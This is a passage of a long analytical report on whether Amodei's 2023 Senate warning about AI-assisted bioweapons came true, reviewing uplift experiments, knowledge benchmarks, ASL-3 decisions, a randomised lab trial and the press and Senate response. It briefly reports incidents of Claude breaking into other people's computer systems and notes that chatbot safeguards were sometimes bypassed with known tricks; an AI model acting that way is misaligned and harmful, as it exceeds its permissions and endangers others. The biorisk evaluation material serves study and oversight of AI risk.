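The framework is limited as a test of Amodei's testimony because he made a forecast, and a comparison in 2023 could only have measured that year's models. A result of zero would not have ruled out a real danger two years later, and a positive result would not have shown how quickly the danger was growing. Only a series of comparisons, with the same task and a fresh baseline each time, can test such a forecast. Even then, someone has to work out how a given improvement on a test affects the chance of an attack. Researchers have since studied this problem in its own right, for example in Righetti's report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025).

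### Skill that nobody writes down

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected that models cannot replace tacit knowledge gained in the laboratory, so some obstacles remain even when a person has all the information. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess biological threats, has similarly argued that analysts who count materials and published instructions tend to overlook the skills, teams and working conditions that turn instructions into results.

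If they are right, Anthropic's specialists could have judged every answer correctly and the warning could still have been wrong. The argument also usefully corrects press coverage. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) complained that many headlines gave the impression that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within any malicious person's reach.

But "tacit knowledge" covers two things that a model would affect differently. Some of it can't be taught by a book, such as a surgeon's feel for how hard to press. Some could easily be written down, such as which instruments tend to jam, but the surgeon has never had a reason to do so. A model may pick up the second kind from online discussions or work it out from general principles. Casagrande's colleague had found that models could help with common laboratory problems, which are largely of this kind. The disagreement between Anthropic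 and the historians of weapons programmes therefore depends on how much tacit knowledge is impossible to write down and how much merely hasn't been. History can't settle this, because the scientists in those programmes had no machine that could answer their questions.

In September 2025, Anthropic replied to sceptics at length in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, addressing the baseline objection first. It argued that the internet is "cluttered with contradictory and misleading information" and that a web page cannot help someone who runs into difficulty halfway through an unfamiliar process. Anthropic had also run controlled trials in which participants spent up to two days writing a plan, some with only the internet and others with an unprotected version of Claude as well. Biodefence specialists marked the plans, and those written with Claude's newest models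 scored much higher. Titus had asked for this kind of comparison, but the trials used models two years newer than the one in Amodei's testimony, so they could not show that Amodei had been right about the older model.

Anthropic had less evidence on tacit knowledge. In 2024 it had given eight people basic laboratory tasks. Some had help from Claude, and the rest had only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, and it suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people had thought.

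A pilot with eight people cannot tell us much. If Anthropic divided them equally and counted successes and failures, the result would have passed the usual statistical test only if all four people with Claude succeeded and all four without it failed. A smaller benefit would have gone unnoticed, and the tasks were too easy to reveal one. The internet group's good performance suggests that beginners are more capable than Ouagrham-Gormley's argument implies, but it also raises the baseline and leaves less for a model to add, which is awkward for Anthropic. Anthropic said the pilot gave no strong evidence either way, and it was helping to pay for a much larger laboratory study.

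The 2025 reply is more modest in tone than the 2023 testimony. Anthropic called AI and biological risk a matter of low probability and high impact, and admitted that its own staff debated how large the risk was and whether anyone could meaningfully estimate it. This is consistent with Amodei's testimony, which described a substantial risk that models would become capable of helping with an attack, not that an attack would follow. But a senator in 2023 would have benefited from hearing the probability of that capability and the probability of an attack separately.

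### What secrecy kept from outsiders

In autumn 2023, a writer using the name 1a3orn looked up every source on biological risk in a policy paper about open-weight models. 1a3orn published the results in *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who worry about AI. 1a3orn thought none of the sources gave good evidence for restricting open models. The best were Anthropic's statements, but those rested on data that nobody outside the company could see and on Anthropic's reading of it. The rest led back to a single experiment without a control group. 1a3orn called the result "an illusion of evidence", because a reader who saw a long list of references would assume that at least some contained a measurement.

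The replies to *Propaganda or Science* were fairly sympathetic to its criticism of the evidence but much less so to its conclusion. Several people pointed out that the policy paper had said developers should assess each model and be willing to keep some closed, not that existing models were too dangerous to release. 1a3orn accepted that the essay should have paid more attention to this distinction, but complained that the paper used predictions about distant models to justify immediate policies. A commenter posting as "a g", who had co-authored one of the experiments with open-weight models, agreed that the work did not really show whether such models were worse than an internet search.

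An employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that had produced some of the research, said that people who work on biological risk base their views partly on evidence they cannot share. Readers who see only the evidence that can be shared will therefore find the argument weaker than the specialists do. The employee also acknowledged that if a specialist misunderstands secret evidence, nobody else can correct the mistake.

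Such evidence is called an information hazard, meaning true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. Anthropic described the details of its study as "highly sensitive" and published only general conclusions. It had good reason to, because Gryphon had aimed its questions at the gaps in knowledge that stop attackers. An attacker could have used a list of the questions to work out what to learn, and a list of the correct answers would have been even more dangerous.

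This reason does not apply equally to everything that Anthropic kept to itself.

| What an outsider would want to know | Would publishing it help an attacker? | Public by the end of 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested the model, and on what terms | No | Gryphon's part in it, but not the terms |
| How many questions they asked, and how often | Hardly | Roughly, from Casagrande |
| Total scores for the new model and older ones | Hardly, if nobody can tell which questions they cover | No |
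| How markers judged answers, and how often they disagreed | Not if described in general terms | No |
| The questions and the correct answers | Yes | No |

Outsiders could check Gryphon's credentials, but not the quality of its questions and marking or how fast the models had improved. Anthropic could have made the rate of improvement much easier to judge by publishing two totals.

Secrecy can also hide disagreement among the specialists. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic mentioned any in 2023. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported that experts' conclusions from tests of a newer model were "mixed". Disclosing this revealed nothing dangerous, and it makes the rest of the account easier to believe.

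1a3orn replied to the SecureBio employee that an organisation that wants new laws on the strength of secret information should be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence and funding. It should also explain what would prove it wrong, and pay people who disagree with it to take part in the research. Anthropic met this very high standard only in part. It gave a time frame, admitted that the present effect was probably small and asked for outside scrutiny. But it did not say what result would change its mind, and Amodei described the secret finding and asked for legislation in the same five-minute speech.

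No organisation could satisfy 1a3orn completely, and the standard of evidence should depend on what the organisation is asking for. A ban on releasing open-weight models would deprive many people of something useful, so a government should want strong evidence before imposing one. Amodei asked mainly for compulsory safety tests. These would also have been a burden, but they would have produced some of the missing evidence, so thin evidence is a weaker argument against them than against a permanent restriction.

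### Ways to check a secret finding

Amodei offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted one. According to the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, senators also attended three briefings on AI in the summer of 2023. The last was the first classified briefing for all senators solely on AI. Closed briefings let senators ask questions without giving attackers useful information. But in a private briefing the company chooses the evidence, and few senators knew enough biology to tell which questions to ask.

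A senator could learn more from a secret briefing by bringing a specialist independent of the company and asking for the most reassuring results as well as the most alarming. Even then, the public would have to trust the senator, who could not explain to voters why the evidence was or wasn't convincing.

A company can also publish its methods while keeping its questions private. It can release a digital fingerprint of the question file in advance, so that an inspector can later confirm that nobody altered the questions after seeing the results. Anthropic's 2025 account of its planning trials described the two groups, the time limit and the marking. Outsiders could then criticise the design, which they could not do in 2023, but they still could not detect badly chosen questions or lenient marking.

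That requires someone independent to see the material, though not necessarily all of it. Suppose an outside specialist re-marks 60 answers chosen at random from thousands and agrees with every original mark. If more than 5% of all the original marks were wrong, the chance of complete agreement would be less than 5%. The specialist could do this in a few days in a secure room.

Governments are obvious candidates to do this testing because they already protect secrets about weapons and know more than any company about who might want to use them. Amodei wrote in his prepared statement that it would be natural for government and third parties to take the lead, and that public funding would allow research on measurement "in the public interest rather than tied to a corporation". Ng, who disagreed with Amodei about much else, suggested involving the health and homeland security departments in studying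 the biological risk.

Governments have less money and fewer AI specialists than the companies they would be checking. Russell told the July hearing that about $10 billion a month was going into start-ups working on general-purpose AI, roughly ten times what the entire National Science Foundation received. Ng made the same point about salaries. Governments are not neutral either, since they may want their own country's companies to succeed.

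Bengio made a case for using people outside both industry and government. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, when Senator Klobuchar asked why researchers needed access to data from social media companies, he replied that many academics have no commercial ties and have a reputation to protect. "They're not perfect," he said, but he thought them "a very good yardstick". The same reasoning applies to secret biological tests, because a consultant who criticises a client may lose the client, while an academic loses standing among colleagues by approving a bad study. Bengio had already said that research on defences against dangerous AI should not be for profit, and later in the hearing he asked Congress to invest directly in non-profit organisations that work on safety. He accepted that some of the research on defences should remain classified and be shared only with trusted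 parties.

Independent researchers can do little without access to what they are studying. Russell told the same senators that his group had negotiated for three years with a large social media platform for permission to study its data, and that the company withdrew at the end. An official at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, told him he was about the tenth person to tell that story. A company that can end a study at any time has considerable influence over the results, even if it doesn't pay the researchers.

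Payment may therefore matter less than it seems. In discussing how markets keep information truthful, Russell also mentioned the auditors who check companies' accounts. Companies pay their auditors, but investors still rely on them because the law sets what they must examine and punishes them for approving false figures. Gryphon had no such protection in 2023. It could test only what Anthropic allowed, and no law required it to tell the Senate what it found. Omaar (2023), the think-tank analyst, suggested a non-profit institute that would start with a government grant and look for signs of human-level AI. She proposed that companies take part voluntarily, which would not solve the problem of access.

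All four kinds of check exist in some form in 2026, though mostly because companies agree to them. Senators can still ask for briefings, and Anthropic publishes much more about its methods than it did three years earlier. By September 2025 it was letting the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test models before release, under arrangements it described as voluntary. In the summer of 2026 the company was planning to have METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, independently review incidents in which Claude had broken into other people's computer systems. That September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. How much those evaluators can tell the public about a secret finding will depend on who chooses them, what they are allowed to see, and whether they can publish a conclusion the company dislikes.

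## Whether the two-to-three-year forecast came true

Amodei told the Senate on 25 July 2023 that the danger could arrive in two to three years. That period ran from July 2025 to July 2026, so the forecast can now be compared with what happened.

In his prepared statement, Amodei forecast "a substantial risk" that, without appropriate safeguards, models would be able to supply all the missing knowledge. Blumenthal had already cited a shorter timeline in his opening remarks, saying that some of the witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away and that it might be less, according to Hendrix's transcript. Amodei kept to his range of two to three years for most of the afternoon. When he urged Hawley to speed up construction of American chip factories, he contrasted the five to seven years they would take with the "2 to 3 years for some of these very scary applications",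 according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He later told Hawley to aim at 2025 and 2026, with some chance of 2024.

Amodei forecast a substantial risk, not a certainty, and in the interview with Patel, published two weeks after the hearing, he said that it could be 50-50. A single outcome cannot prove such a forecast wrong. How much of what he described came about depends on what he meant, and his words could refer to three different things.

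- **Knowledge.** Models can supply the hard-to-find information that used to require a specialist.
- **Plans.** People with a model write better plans for an attack than people with only the internet.
- **Laboratory work.** People with little training succeed at practical tasks with a model's help when they would otherwise have failed.

The forecast was about knowledge, since Amodei spoke of models filling in "all the missing pieces". He then said this could greatly widen the range of people with the technical capability for an attack, which would be true only if the knowledge also helped them in a laboratory. He made no forecast about written plans, which matter here mainly because researchers can test them without letting anyone near dangerous materials.

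Amodei also did not predict that models would invent new weapons. In 2026 Anthropic began to use separate thresholds for help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and help with novel ones (CB-2). His testimony described gaps in people's knowledge of existing production processes, so CB-1 is much closer to his forecast. The forecast could therefore have been right even if models fell well short of CB-2.

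### Two experiments on the models of 2023

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a controlled experiment on models from around the time of the hearing. The experiments show what models could do at the start of the forecast period, but they cannot show whether the forecast came true.

RAND ran the small planning experiment that Casagrande had described to the December forum. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had fifteen teams play attackers in one of four scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eleven also had the summer 2023 version of one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. Four biology specialists and four security specialists then scored every plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility.

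The plans written with a model were not significantly more viable than those written without one. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, a forum post from the time, quotes RAND as saying that every plan scored "somewhere between being untenable and problematic".

This is more reassuring than Casagrande's preliminary account, in which teams with a model did significantly better on the operational side. RAND's published key findings do not mention that advantage, which may have shrunk by the time RAND finished its analysis.

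The scoring could also explain some of the difference. RAND's viability score is the geometric mean of the biological and operational marks (the square root of their product). A plan that scores 3 for biology and 4 for operations has a viability of about 3.5, and raising the operational mark to 5 raises viability only to about 3.9. RAND had a good reason to combine the marks this way, because a well-organised attack with unworkable biology would fail. But a reader who sees only the combined score could miss a real effect on one half of the task.

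With four teams in one group and eleven in the other, RAND would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, more than one and a half times the standard deviation (a measure of how much teams vary). Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the members' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to a model. They also noted that they had not measured how far the models fell short, so the result did not show how soon a better model might close the gap. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought that because the experiment covered only planning, RAND may have overstated its case in concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack.

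OpenAI ran a larger experiment with Gryphon. The Decoder reported that OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 undergraduates who had taken at least one biology course. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of people's answers, too small to be conclusive. OpenAI was judging its own model and had an obvious interest in a mild result, but RAND, which was not selling a model, had also found no significant effect.

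Both results fit Anthropic's July 2023 opinion that the effect was probably small at the time. They fit less well with Amodei's claim that the missing knowledge was not on Google, since RAND found that the models' most troubling answers generally matched information already on the internet. A test of the forecast should therefore use a baseline of close to zero uplift in 2023.

### What the models learned

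The clearest change since then has been in what models know. In April 2025, TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported on a test that SecureBio had developed with researchers at the Center for AI Safety, MIT and a Brazilian university. Test-takers read descriptions of laboratory experiments that have gone wrong and identify the most likely problem. The developers tried to write questions that a search engine could not answer. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio said earlier tests had shown that models were good at academic information, but not whether they knew things that scientists usually learn from more experienced colleagues.

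Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on the same test from 26.9% to 33.6% between its June and October 2024 versions. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that the latest models scored between 55% and 61% by 2026, and compared this with the performance of teams of leading virologists.

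The last column of this table shows what these scores would mean for someone who runs into three problems of this difficulty, gets one try at each, and cannot continue without the right answer. It assumes that success on one problem doesn't affect the chance of success on the next.

| Who took the test | Score | Chance of solving three such problems |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialities | 22% | 1% |
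| Novices using models, 2026 | 28% | 2% |
| OpenAI's o3 alone, 2025 | 44% | 8% |
| The latest models alone, 2026 | 55–61% | 17–23% |

The virologists' 1% understates how well they do at work, where their experiments often succeed and they can repeat an experiment, look something up or ask a colleague. The test therefore makes models look better compared with working scientists than they are. It is still good evidence for Amodei's forecast about knowledge, because the forecast only required models to supply what someone without a virologist would lack, not to outperform working virologists.

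The novices' score is harder to reconcile with the rest of his testimony. In a study published in February 2026 by the research division of Scale AI, an American company, novices with access to models got only about half as many answers right as the best models did alone. Some novices presumably failed to get the information they needed from the models because they asked poor questions or didn't recognise a good answer.

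For the forecast to come true, models also had to give correct answers consistently, because the models of 2023 had failed largely through unreliability. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models could reliably write laboratory protocols for sensitive work. In the same month, two RAND scientists showed that commercial models could help with one of the hardest stages of making a virus. Both findings, which Hindustan Times summarised, came from outside the AI companies and fell within Amodei's two-to-three-year window.

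Some specialists who test models for the companies have also become more alarmed. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) relayed a New York Times report in which David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said of a chatbot he was testing, "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it." This is one expert's anecdote and, like the red teaming of 2023, it lacks a comparison group. But it bears on an important doubt about the red teaming, which was that a novice would not know what to ask. Not knowing the right question is less of a safeguard if a model offers the next step unprompted.

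Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. Amodei's critics had argued in 2023 that the information was already public. The companies may be right about the answers the Times saw, but Anthropic cannot easily defend its chatbot this way while also maintaining that models supply what a search engine cannot.

### Better plans and the decision to apply ASL-3

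Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, published in March 2025, described small experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the company's newest model, in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Some participants were Anthropic employees, and others came from an outside firm, Sepal AI. Groups with a recent Claude model "seemed to outperform" groups with only the internet.

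The tentative wording was appropriate because the groups were small and Anthropic's employees probably know better than most people how to get useful answers from Claude. Even the best plan written with a model would have failed. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps and did not yet substantially raise the risk. It added that they were getting closer to the threshold for ASL-3 protections.

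Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 to it. In the planning trials that Anthropic later cited to sceptics, people with this model had scored much higher than the internet group and written plans with substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific or technical education develop such weapons.

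In March, Anthropic said it had not seen models reliably get a novice through the whole process. In May, it said it could not rule out that a model would give such a person significant help. These statements could both be true of the same model, so the change between them need not mean a sudden leap. Claude Opus 4 did better in the trials, but Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution and did not claim to have shown that the model had crossed the threshold.

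The timing fits the forecast well. Anthropic applied ASL-3 twenty-two months after the hearing. On 17 July 2025, about a week before the two-year mark, ChatGPT agent became the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" biological capability under its own rules. Google also strengthened its precautions that year. Hindustan Times reported that all three companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

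Three companies reaching the same conclusion is weaker confirmation than it seems, because each judged its own models against a threshold it had written itself. The companies were also watching one another. Once Anthropic said it could not rule out the danger, a competitor with an equally capable model would have found it awkward to claim that it could. Their decisions show that the people with the most access to the models thought the danger plausible enough to spend money on, but not how great the danger was.

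The planning trials provide some evidence, but Anthropic read too much into one comparison. It described the trials as an update to a similar 2023 experiment by RAND, which had found no significant difference between plans written with and without a model, and it attributed the change in results to better models. Better models are very likely part of the explanation. But Anthropic's participants had at most two days, while RAND's teams had seven weeks and usually included someone with experience in biology. A model that saves people time will look more useful when they have little of it. RAND could find out how much of the difference comes from the models by repeating its experiment with new ones.

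Anthropic did say that written trials were "imperfect proxies" for real attempts, which also depend on practical skill, materials and persistence.

### What happened in a laboratory

The best evidence about practical skill comes from a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The trial was evidently the larger study that Anthropic had been helping to fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

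The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological science. They all received four hours of training in using language models, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with language models blocked. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody taught them how to do the work or told them which materials to use.

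Participants attempted five tasks that together simulated the work of producing a virus. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many participants completed the three central tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
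| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. The last row meets that standard, but it covers only one of several tasks and only the participants who kept attending. Looking at enough subgroups will turn up some low P values by chance.

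On the main outcome, the two groups differed by one person. The models clearly did not produce a dramatic effect, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

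The trial was so imprecise because hardly anyone succeeded. When planning it, the researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the central tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters in a separate survey had expected 12% and 27%. Under both sets of estimates, models would more than double the success rate. With a true baseline of 6.6%, the sample-size formula given earlier suggests that models would have had to raise success to about 22% for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

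Amodei's warning depended on specialists' judgement of how much a model's answers would help someone else. The specialists who forecast this trial's results made a similar judgement about newer models, and they overestimated both how easy the work would be and how much the models would help.

Hong and colleagues also looked for smaller effects by combining all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86% probability that access helped at all. People with access also got further through the tasks. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, they found that a larger share of the group with access completed each of 21 steps. The benefit was probably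 real but modest, and too small for many more people to finish the tasks in eight weeks.

The failures have two main explanations, with very different implications for the forecast. If novices failed because the work takes hands-on practice, better models will not help them much. Some evidence supports this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy after seeing someone do it. And people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

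But Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that incorrect advice was frequent, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. These errors are reassuring about the models of mid-2025 but offer little reassurance about later ones, since developers are trying to eliminate them.

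The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find. They also simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a single project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and practise getting better answers out of a model. About 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the simplest way to show what has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst a frontier model could do.

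The Frontier Model Forum and the biosecurity charity Sentinel Bio were among the study's funders. Each had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication, but neither had authority over the design. The study's ties to the industry are not much of a reason to doubt its largely negative result, since that result does not suit a company that has warned the Senate about biological weapons.

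### How the forecast scores

Amodei did well on knowledge, probably well on plans, and has not been vindicated on laboratory work.

| What he might have meant | Result by July 2026 | Who produced the main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models supply the missing knowledge | Mostly true, though "all the missing pieces" was too strong | SecureBio and its academic partners, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND |
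| Models improve written plans | Probably true from May 2025 | Anthropic, testing its own models |
| Models enable novices to succeed in a laboratory | Not shown for the models of mid-2025; unknown for later ones | Active Site, with partial industry funding |

Most people who heard Amodei say that models would fill in the gaps would consider the forecast in the first row close enough. In 2023, models got important steps right only some of the time, and within his window they were beating specialists at problems from the specialists' own work. Even this part of the forecast could be said to have failed if "all" is taken literally, though that would be harsh. The latest models still got about four in ten of SecureBio's questions wrong, and the laboratory trial found frequent errors in work that a trained biologist would consider fairly ordinary.

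The result for plans is less certain because it comes from one company's tests of its own products. Biodefence specialists graded the plans, which helps, but Anthropic chose the task, the time limit and the participants. If RAND or a government institute repeated the trial and found a similar difference, the result would be hard to dispute.

Laboratory work matters most for public safety. Active Site's trial ended four weeks after Amodei's two-to-three-year window began, so it is a good test of whether the danger had arrived by the two-year mark. It probably had not, at least for novices with eight weeks to work. The trial is not a test of the three-year mark, because the models available in July 2026 were up to a year newer than those in the trial.

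Few of these experiments tested people with prior training. The laboratory trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. A model that cannot turn a beginner into a virologist might still greatly help a competent biologist working outside their speciality, who could recognise bad advice and already has the manual skills. Casagrande had reported in 2023 that models could help experienced scientists with parts of the task outside their training. Amodei spoke of widening the range of capable people and did not say that the people added would be beginners.

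Amodei's forecast was more accurate about knowledge, and probably about plans, than a 2023 prediction that models would still be no better than a search engine by 2026 would have been. On the evidence so far, it was rather less accurate than the view that information was not the main obstacle. Critics of the testimony often held both views, so the two are easy to confuse.

### Why safeguards make the forecast hard to test

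Amodei's written forecast applied only if nobody introduced appropriate safeguards, and companies did introduce them. If no attack follows, that won't show whether the forecast was right, because the outcome would fit both his view that safeguards were needed and a sceptic's view that there was never much risk.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by switching the safeguards off. Anthropic did so in its planning trials, and Active Site's participants used models without the companies' classifiers. These experiments test what models could do without safeguards, which was the forecast's condition, so filters on the public versions can't explain poor performance. But researchers need a developer's cooperation to test a closed model this way, which gives the companies some control over who checks their claims.

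It is also unclear whether the safeguards are good enough to count as "appropriate". The experts who spoke to the New York Times had received detailed answers from several widely available chatbots, and SFist reported that people could sometimes get past the restrictions with well-known tricks. One expert compared the protections to a "flimsy wooden fence". If he is right, the condition in Amodei's forecast was at least partly met, and the absence of an attack is slight evidence against the models being dangerous. It would be almost no evidence if the safeguards were good.

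Even with no safeguards, though, the absence of an attack would be only weak evidence that models had not raised the risk, because such attacks are so rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, who runs a research organisation concerned with humanity's long-term survival, on why there is so little terrorism: "most people don't want to do terrorism". Those who do rarely have the necessary expertise. Suppose that, without AI, somebody makes a serious attempt at a biological attack once every five years and has a 5% chance of succeeding. The chance of a successful attack in any one year is then 1%. If models triple the chance that an attempt succeeds, this rises to 3%. The chance of no successful attack during Amodei's window would then be 99% without AI and 97% with it.

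Amodei's medium-term forecast was about people misusing models, and he put autonomous systems in a separate, later category. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published in October 2026, found no public evidence that an AI agent had independently begun a biological-weapons project, but that finding doesn't help much in judging the medium-term forecast.

Open-weight models may eventually provide a better test, since users can often remove the restrictions that developers trained into them. If an open model becomes as capable as the closed models that led companies to take precautions in 2025, safeguards will no longer explain the outcome. Researchers will also be able to study the model without asking a company's permission.

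Governments are beginning to pay for more of this work. In 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, meant to speed up medical research and prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that the lab would have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it won't be entirely independent of the companies whose models it studies.

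A laboratory like this could settle the most important part of the forecast by repeating Active Site's trial with newer models and more people. If 6.6% of novices still succeeded with only the internet, the trial would need about 315 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Active Site recruited, to have a good chance of detecting that a model had doubled the rate. Each participant would have to spend two months in a laboratory.

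## How senators and the public received the warning

Nobody could check Amodei's forecast in July 2023, so senators and reporters had to judge it partly by who backed it. If citing biosecurity experts made a difference, there should be some sign of it in the senators' questions, the news coverage or the laws that followed.

### What the senators asked about

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal opened the hearing with fears he had heard from people around the country, including that of an out-of-control machine creating "pandemic-grade viruses". He told the witnesses that their written testimony had reinforced these fears, and he called their views "objective, fact-based".

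The senator did not mention the biosecurity study at this point. He welcomed the witnesses as "three true experts," so he seems to have regarded Amodei as an expert in his own right. If he already trusted Amodei, he had less need to rely on the specialists behind Amodei's testimony.

Blumenthal's first question was about threats to the 2024 election, and the other senators followed with concerns of their own.

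| Senator | Main subjects of their questions | Asked about biological danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal | Elections, countermeasures, foreign competitors, safety brakes, incident reports, testers' qualifications, open-weight models | In two questions |
| Hawley | Google's stake in Anthropic, chips and Taiwan, workers in Kenya, priorities for Congress, payment for personal data | No |
| Klobuchar | Fake election videos, phone scams, researchers' access to data | No |
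| Blackburn | Privacy, self-regulation, musicians' livelihoods | No |

Ossoff attended, but the transcript records no questions from him. Amodei returned to biology more often than anyone else during the two-and-a-quarter-hour hearing, in answers about incident reports, open-weight models and what Congress should do first.

The senators may still have taken the warning seriously. Senators often use their few minutes of questioning on causes they have already adopted. Klobuchar chaired the Rules Committee and was working on election bills, and Blackburn represented Tennessee, which has a large music industry. Amodei had also offered a private briefing, so some senators may have saved their questions for that. But nobody publicly asked who the experts were, how they had tested the model or how sure they were, or challenged their findings.

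Blumenthal, the senator who showed the most alarm about biology, also changed the warning as he repeated it. In his second round of questions, he spoke of viruses, pandemics and toxic chemicals as effects of "superhuman AI", which he thought might be only a couple of years away. He imagined a system that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own". The biosecurity experts had studied whether a chatbot could help a person, so part of his alarm was about something they had not tested. Amodei separated the two dangers in his answer and said truly autonomous models would come later, but he did not point out that Blumenthal had combined them.

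Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal quoted the phrase "world-class biosecurity experts" back to Amodei when asking about testers' qualifications. This was the best sign that the experts had made an impression, but Blumenthal did not ask what they had found. In his closing remarks, he mentioned medicine only as a benefit of AI, in curing cancer and screening X-rays, and said nothing about biological attacks.

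### What reporters and advocates passed on

Reuters' report of the hearing, which The Star carried, mentioned the experts in half a sentence. Blumenthal was the only senator who talked about biology, but Reuters opened by saying that senators from both parties had expressed alarm, focusing on a possible biological attack. Hawley, the Republican in the story, wanted safeguards to make AI "good for the American people", and he had just listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security.

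Reuters also quoted Blumenthal as saying, "The experts building these systems are warning of human extinction." The official transcript does not contain that sentence, though in it he makes a similar point at greater length. Reuters may have taken the quotation from a written version of his remarks. In both versions, the experts he meant were people who work on AI, not biosecurity specialists.

Bloomberg News reported the warning about biological weapons without mentioning the experts or their study, so its readers would have taken it as the opinion of a chief executive. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favours regulation, also left them out of its selection of quotations, *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023). Its passage from Amodei begins with the "straightforward extrapolation", which he had mentioned immediately after describing the experts' work and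 admitting that current models were incomplete and unreliable. Readers therefore got the forecast without the evidence for it or the main reason for caution.

In November, Semafor paid much more attention to the specialists. It named Gryphon and quoted Casagrande, but also interviewed biosecurity specialists who were less worried. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that nobody could predict how a newly released pathogen would interact with human populations. Semafor's reporter concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that language models would increase the risk of bioterrorism. She found that AI researchers who worried about biological weapons rarely mentioned the objections of people who study biosecurity.

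There are only four accounts here, but they suggest that the experts had little influence on the first reports, and that closer attention to the experts did not necessarily help Amodei. A reporter who learns that a warning rests on specialist opinion has good reason to call other specialists.

### Bills, a framework and an executive order

On 18 July 2023, a week before Amodei testified, Senators Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, announced the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act and a companion bill. The first would have required a senior health department official to assess the risks that AI posed to public health and national security. The second would have required the health secretary to prepare a strategy for dealing with the misuse of AI, particularly for biological or chemical weapons, according to *Budd, Markey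 Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, from Budd's office.

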